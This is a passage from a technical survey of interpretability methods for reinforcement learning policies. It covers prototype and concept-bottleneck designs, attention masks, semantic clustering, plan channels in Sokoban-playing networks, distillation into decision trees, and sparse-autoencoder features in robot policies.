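To test the explanations, two groups of 25 people rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. Only one group had seen the prototypes. In ten situations, the car drove safely on an ordinary track. In the other ten, new road types and red obstacles caused it to fail. Both groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary track. For the failures, the group that had seen the prototypes gave lower ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate safety.

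But the second group received no explanation, only a statement that the car had learned from "millions of simulations", which may have encouraged trust. Every failure also happened on an unfamiliar track, so someone who had just seen pictures of ordinary roads could notice the difference without understanding how the car chooses its actions. Kenny and colleagues made a stronger comparison in their own study, which included standard explanation methods. They found that PW-Net helped people both to judge when to trust the agent and to perform the task.

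The automatic method also stores only one prototype per action, so braking for a bend and braking for an obstacle must share a prototype. For tasks with continuous controls, it labels each state by the control with the largest absolute value. If a walking robot's strongest command is to its knee, the state gets the same label whether the command bends or straightens the knee.

A PW-Net computes its scores from its prototypes, so the explanation is faithful to the wrapped policy, though not necessarily to the original one. The encoder is unchanged and unexplained. As with ProtoPNet, two states may have similar features for reasons that people can't see in the images.

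### Objects and named features

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduced SCoBots, which apply the concept bottleneck to agents. One component finds the objects in the last few frames and records properties such as their positions. Another computes relations between the objects, and a third chooses the action from those relations. Designers can train each component separately.

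In Pong, for example, the first component might place the ball at height 40 in one frame and 46 in the next, with the paddle at 30. The second would then compute that the ball is 16 above the paddle and rising by 6 per frame. A rule such as "move up if the ball is more than 5 above the paddle" is easy to check. This design handles position and motion directly, whereas an ordinary concept score indicates only whether something is present.

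The action selector has to be readable too. The work on SCoBots cites a proof that any ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree, but the tree can be far too large to read. A network with 32 ReLU units has up to 2³² (more than four billion) patterns of active and inactive units, and the tree may need a separate branch for each. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) instead uses a set of rules to choose the action. It also trains the object finder without labels and applies the system to Atari games.

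Someone still has to decide which properties matter. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) hands this job to models that process both images and text. Its method, iTRACE, has four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives a description of the task and some example frames, and lists the features that a player would need. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, along with the skier's sideways speed.
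2. Another model writes a program that calculates the features from an image already divided into segments. The researchers request 50 versions, discard those that fail on test images, and keep the version whose output is most common.
3. A convolutional network learns to reproduce the program's output from 7,000 images. This makes the calculation about 20,000 times as fast, and without it, training one policy would take weeks.
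4. Reinforcement learning trains a decision tree on the features. Each branch compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf calculates the action probabilities from a few features.

In a grid world where the agent has to find a red ball, the tree's rule was to turn left and search when the view was empty. On this task, the skiing game and a motorway simulation, the tree performed close to a convolutional network trained directly on the pixels and better than an ordinary neural network that used the same named features. Making the last step readable therefore reduced performance only slightly in these three simple environments. The researchers did not test whether people could understand the trees and relied on an earlier user study of similar ones.

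The tree is only as reliable as its inputs. In some example images for the skiing game, the vision-language model labelled a decoration as the skier. The researchers report that the resulting program still worked, but they measured the convolutional network's accuracy against the program's output, not the true positions. If the program made a mistake, the network would learn to repeat it and still get a good score.

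As in other concept bottlenecks, the convolutional network that computes the named features stays opaque. On unusual images, its output for "skier's position" might depend on a tree or a shadow. iTRACE trains this network before the decision tree, which at least makes leakage less likely, where features encode information beyond what their names describe.

### Keeping track of position

A heat map over the game image can show where a policy network gets its information, but ordinary convolution makes the locations imprecise. Neighbouring filter windows overlap, so a single ball affects several positions in the feature map. Enlarging that map to the size of the image can then shift the highlighted area or show the ball twice.

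In *Pay Attention to What and Where*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) move each filter in the first layers by its full width, so its windows never overlap. The first filters cover three-by-three blocks of pixels, and the next cover two-by-two blocks of the result. An 84-by-84-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid of cells, each of which depends only on its own six-by-six block of pixels.

Two small fully connected layers then give each cell a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight, so a cell with a weight near zero passes on almost nothing. The grid of weights is the mask that people see. Ordinary overlapping convolutions process the weighted features and choose the action.

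Pham and Cangelosi trained this network on 57 Atari games and compared its scores with those of human players:

| Network | Larger average | Smaller average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 922% | 140% |
| Ordinary convolutions with a mask | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping layers and mask only | 896% | 134% |
| Full design | 944% | 157% |

The published table labels the larger figures as medians and the smaller ones as means. These labels are probably swapped, since a few games with very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median. Either way, the full design did at least as well as the ordinary network. Scores fell without the later convolutions, which the researchers attribute to a loss of shared weights. But a non-overlapping filter still uses the same weights at every position, and the drop could equally be due to the smaller network having fewer layers.

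The masks in the published examples follow balls, cars and enemies closely. But no outside participants judged them, and the researchers describe their claim of clear masks in all 57 games as intuitive. When an agent got stuck doing nothing, its mask blurred, and the researchers had to repeat the training on games such as Tennis.

Unlike an ordinary heat map, the mask limits where information can come from, but it does not show what the network extracts from a cell or how that affects the action. A bright spot on the ball could appear whether the policy follows the ball or moves away from it. The network also receives four frames at once, so the spot may reflect the ball's position, its speed or both.

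### Grouping situations by meaning

*Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) uses clusters to describe whole situations rather than objects or places. It adds a small network to IMPALA that reduces the features of each game state to a point on a plane, keeping similar states close together. The method then assigns each point to the nearest of eight learned centres and adds that cluster's number to the features the policy uses.

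Because the images an agent sees change as it learns, the clustering loss starts with a low weight. The weight rises with the agent's average score until that score reaches 80% of the game's maximum, so the clusters have little influence until the agent plays reasonably well.

In the game Ninja, one cluster contained states in which the character was preparing to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained the final approach to a mushroom at the right-hand end. States in the same cluster often looked quite different. Their average distance from the cluster's mean image was 141.5 in the trained network and 87.6 in an untrained one, so the trained network was not just grouping similar images. On the easy setting, with three random seeds per game, rewards stayed close to those of the ordinary network.

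Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and rated three statements about them on a scale from 1 to 5, such as that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5. But the raters had no randomly grouped clips for comparison, and one statement was that the clips matched a description the raters had already been given. People tend to agree in such cases, so the ratings are weaker evidence than a test in which participants have to predict something.

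The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand. In the game Jumper, using four clusters mixed several behaviours together, while using twelve split single behaviours apart. A cluster is also much coarser than a decision. Within the "preparing to jump" cluster, the policy still has to choose when to jump, using the same opaque features as before.

The clusters revealed some unexpected dependencies. In Jumper, the player uses a radar in the corner of the screen to look for a carrot. When Zhang and colleagues erased the carrot from an image, the state stayed in the cluster for touching the carrot, apparently because the radar had not changed. In Ninja, states joined the mushroom cluster when the right-hand wall was in view, even if there was no mushroom. In one such case, the character kept walking back and forth along a ledge. The CoinRun network similarly relied on the end wall.

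## How much of a whole policy network has been explained

Policy designs with prototypes, named features or masks make one part of a network readable and leave the rest opaque. An explanation of a whole policy would have to meet four requirements:

- It covers every step from the pixels to the action, including the layers that recognise objects.
- It predicts what the network will do in new situations. In the maze network, "the way to the cheese is up" described channel 121 correctly on the training mazes but not when the cheese was elsewhere.
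- The behaviour stays the same when researchers replace parts of the network with the mechanism they have described, as they did with the handmade curve detectors in InceptionV1.
- It comes with a measure of what it leaves out, such as the share of buzzsaw failures in CoinRun that removing the detector did not reproduce.

### Why matching single moves is weak evidence

Researchers often test an explanation by counting how often it predicts the network's next move. A high score can be misleading because a game has many moves. If an explanation matches each move with probability p, independently of the others, it matches all n moves of a game with probability pⁿ. With 95% agreement per move, the chance of matching all the moves in a 100-move game is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With 99.9% agreement, the chance is about 90%.

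Real errors are not independent. An explanation with 95% average agreement could match 95% of games from start to finish if all its errors fell in the other 5%, or none if every 100-move game contained five errors. When the explanation chooses the moves, a wrong move can also lead to positions that the original network seldom reaches, where the explanation may be much less accurate.

Some mismatches are harmless. For example, a player who must go one square up and one square left in an open room can make the moves in either order. A test therefore has to compare whole games and their results as well as single moves.

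### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed explanations of a policy so far concern networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The networks use a design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is convolutional and recurrent, so it keeps its channel values from one move to the next as memory. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one value per board square. The network runs all three layers three times, called ticks, before each move. It learns from reward alone, without a built-in search procedure or model of the rules.

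*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to test whether the memory of such a network contains a plan. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from. The probes used only the 32 values that one layer stored for that square, yet they did far better than probes that received the board. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

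To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They edited the network's memory by adding the probe's direction for "never" on the short route and its direction for the required move at the start of the long route. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of levels and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits using random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

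This is good evidence that the network stores plans and follows them, but a probe cannot show how the network makes a plan. Bush and colleagues examined how the decoded plans grew and concluded that the process resembles a search from the boxes and the targets at once. They did not trace this process through the weights.

### Channels that store planned moves

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026) traces the process through the weights of another DRC network. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many store planned moves directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "box down" channel means the network plans to push a box down from that square.

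To check the labels, they edited channels to make the agent take a different move and counted how often this worked, using 10,000 recorded moves:

| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Planned direction of a box | 20 | 86.3% |
| Planned direction of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several planned directions combined | 29 | not given |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
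| Next move, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not given |
| No label | 21 | not given |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output layers. The 86.3% for box channels is more informative. The score for agent channels is low partly because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included pushes. Edits based on linear probes worked less well, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

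Several channels represent the same direction, partly because they cover different periods. Some mainly represent the next 10 moves, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

### One plan, step by step

Suppose that a box has to move two squares down and two squares right, and that it can start in either direction.

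1. The first two convolutional layers have no ReLU, so the researchers could combine them with the weights that follow into single filters of nine by nine squares. These filters activate the "down" and "right" channels around the box and around the target.
2. Weights that the researchers call plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments by one square per convolution. In the "down" channel, they extend the plan downwards from the box and upwards from the target. Other kernels pass activation from "down" to "right", which adds a turn. They are weaker, so the network tends to plan straight lines.
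3. Targets and obstacles add negative values that stop a plan from running past them.
4. At the box's square, "down" and "right" are now both active. The weights between channels for different directions are mostly negative, so each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. In a similar level that the researchers traced, "down" won during the second move.
5. The agent's channels copy the box's plan, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. They also extend a path from the agent to the box.
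6. Four channels pick out the planned move at the agent's current square, and four more copy it to every square. The output layers use these copies to choose the action.
7. After the move, the image shows the agent and the box in new positions. The first filters then add values of the opposite sign, which erase the completed part of the plan.

The finished plan has "down" active at the box's square and the one below it, and "right" active at the next two squares.

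The extension kernels can also remove a bad plan. Suppose a square on the planned path has a value of 1, the wall beside it has a value of −3, and the kernel adds 0.8 times the neighbour's value. The square's new value is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, which lowers the value of the preceding square at the next convolution. The negative values travel back along the path until an alternative plan becomes stronger.

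The researchers tested this in 512 levels, using cases in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. Negative values therefore account for most of the pruning of distant plans but only about half of the pruning of plans for the next few moves. The researchers point out that short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as suppressing competing directions.

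### Whether the mechanism predicts behaviour

In another test, the researchers set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the previous image alone. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the network solved fell by 57.6% when they zeroed the 59 channels that hold planned directions, and by 10.5% when they zeroed the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also zeroed 37 randomly chosen plan channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. Long-term plans therefore lie mainly in the labelled channels. But the 10.5% drop is not negligible, and the test does not show that the labels describe everything these channels do.

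The mechanism may also explain why the network usually pushes boxes along the shortest path. Each convolution extends a plan by one square, so shorter plans are complete sooner. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished plans in the network's memory, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer plan had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter path.

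They also used the mechanism to repair failures on large boards. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before reaching the target. In the simplified example with a kernel weight of 0.8, a value of 1 falls to 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 after ten squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises it to 0.96, and the value after ten squares to about 0.66. In the real network, multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 raised the largest solvable zigzag level from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. With these weights scaled up, the network also solved a 40-by-40 version of another level that it had originally failed. The factor for boards of that size is 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in an appendix, which also shows a run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop.

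The original output layers only fit the training board's size, so the researchers replaced them with a small linear probe on larger boards. This probe had matched the original layers' next move only 77.9% of the time. It could still solve large levels, which shows that agreement on single moves can be a poor measure of performance.

### What the Sokoban explanation leaves out

The researchers describe the network as "partially" reverse-engineered. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another and back. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

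The labels also describe the labelled channels only roughly. The researchers predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the moves that the network later made. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66 for box channels (about 44% of the variation), 0.48 for channels that combine directions (about 23%), and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because a linear prediction from yes-or-no labels cannot capture plans that build up gradually or that the network rejects.

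The analysis mostly leaves out the cell state, a second set of stored values. Replacing its values from the previous move with their averages lowered performance by about 21%, so the omission matters in some levels.

These tests edit or remove parts of the original network, but none replaces it with a handwritten version of the planning algorithm, which would show whether the described steps are enough to play the game.

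The account also explains very little visual processing. This network receives an image in which each square of the board is a single pixel, and the pixel's colour identifies the object there. The network that Bush and colleagues studied received seven numbers per square instead of an image. Unlike a CoinRun network, which has to recognise a saw by its shape, neither network had to recognise a box by its shape.

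Four more DRC networks, trained from different random seeds, had similar plan channels and extension kernels, and most also had the weights that make directions compete. An automatic method found these channels, but it matched the hand labels for the first network only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7%. The mechanism therefore recurs across training runs, but networks with other designs may solve Sokoban differently.

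### Imitating a policy with a program or tree

Some researchers distil the network, which means replacing it with a simpler policy that imitates it. In the simplest form of distillation, behaviour cloning, they record the network's moves while it plays and train a decision tree to predict them. The tree makes mistakes in positions the network never reached.

The DAgger algorithm corrects this. It lets the tree play, records the move the network would have made in each position the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data, and fits a new tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger for this reason to build the trees from which it derives its explanations.

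Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared about 40,000 imitations of trained networks. The imitations were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and very small neural networks. The researchers rewrote them as plain Python programs that run one operation after another, then measured each program's size and the time it took to choose an action. Size stands for how readable the whole program is, and time for how easily a person can follow a single decision. In a balanced tree with 128 leaves, for example, a person needs seven comparisons to find one action but must read 127 to cover the whole tree.

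DAgger produced better imitations than behaviour cloning on the tasks where the researchers compared them. The imitations almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The best type of program varied by task. A small neural network offered the best balance of reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. None of the imitations solved the game Seaquest, in which the program receives 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong.

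The Atari results are the most relevant to visual policies but the least extensive, accounting for about 400 of the 40,000 imitations. Even these used lists of objects as input instead of images, so another program had already identified the objects.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on this work by removing parts of a tree and recording the reward after each removal. This shows how much performance drops as the tree gets shorter, but not whether the tree computes its decisions the way the network does.

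### Trees from Atari images

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) used a convolutional network to reduce four Atari frames to 16 numbers, which serve as the features. For recorded game states, they calculated each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in the policy's output when the feature is added to each possible combination of the other features.

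They then used these values to sort the states into one cluster per action and looked for a state on the boundary between each pair of clusters. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 9 × 8/2 = 36 such states. They recorded the original policy's action in each boundary state and fitted a decision tree or a formula to these examples.

One of the resulting rules for Ms. Pac-Man chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. The comparisons are easy to follow, but nobody knows whether feature 12 represents a ghost, a wall or a mixture of both. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. They asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to work out the tree's action in four trials. This tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the game situation behind it.

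Agreement with the original policy did not reliably predict success in the game. One formula for Ms. Pac-Man matched the policy in 82.9% of states but scored poorly, while a tree for RoadRunner matched in only 54.7% and played better than the original. That tree may be a useful policy, but it does not explain the original network, because it chooses a different action in almost half of states.

*ReShap* (2026) also builds its Atari trees from 16 unnamed features. It displays only the top three levels of each tree for readability, but reports agreement and reward for the full trees. In one case, the policy repeated one action throughout the recorded games, so the tree shrank to a single leaf. Such a tree matches every recorded move but does not show what the policy would do if the situation changed.

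### Why a good imitation can describe the wrong mechanism

An imitation could match the original perfectly in ordinary play and still work differently. Suppose someone distilled the Sokoban network into the rule "push each box along the shortest path". The rule would fit most of the network's behaviour, but the experiment with the two unfinished plans showed that the network selects the plan that reaches the target first. Only a test inside the network could reveal this difference. Likewise, a search from the box and a search from the target can find the same path, so the path does not show which search produced it.

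As with converted B-cos networks, this matters less if the imitation replaces the original. But a tree that takes its inputs from a convolutional network still depends on that network, which the tree's rules do not explain.

### Features of large robot policies

Many current robot policies are much larger than game-playing networks and use transformers instead of convolutional layers. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that already processes images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements.

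*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) studied individual neurons in two such models, OpenVLA and π0. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's internal values, which the researchers interpreted by listing the words the vector makes more likely. Although the models had been trained to output only movements, many neurons still promoted groups of related words.

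One experiment fixed the activations of 10 or 20 neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" at a high value. In ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the robot's hand moved on average 27.73% farther with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large across settings. The experiment shows that some neurons can influence speed, but it doesn't show how the model normally determines speed.

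Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three robot policies. A program named the resulting features by comparing them with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl", and kept a name only if it also fitted recordings not used to choose it. To test whether these features affect OpenVLA's actions, the researchers fixed one feature at a time at a high value. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in which the arm made the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of equal strength had no such effect.

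The stricter naming rule addresses a problem in earlier work. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and others had found that most sparse autoencoder features in robot policies respond only to a few memorised scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result came partly from averaging all the vectors of a frame before training the autoencoder. When they trained an autoencoder on each vector separately, they found many general features.

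They also used the named features to detect failures. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their system reports that the robot is about to close the gripper too early. On the policy π0.5, the alarm separated failed attempts from successful ones about as well as an alarm based on the full activations, with half as many false alarms. Because the alarm is a weighted sum, the researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed, but this doesn't explain the policy itself. An inactive "near the bowl" feature also does not prove that the policy lacks this information, because other features may carry it.

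These methods can help an engineer diagnose a fault, but they explain only a small part of the network's calculation. The autoencoders describe a layer near the middle of the network, but do not show how earlier layers recognise a bowl or how later layers turn "gripper closing next" into motor commands. Researchers could inspect every channel of the Sokoban network by hand and follow a plan through the weights between channels. OpenVLA has seven billion weights, and neither robot study traces a complete decision through them.
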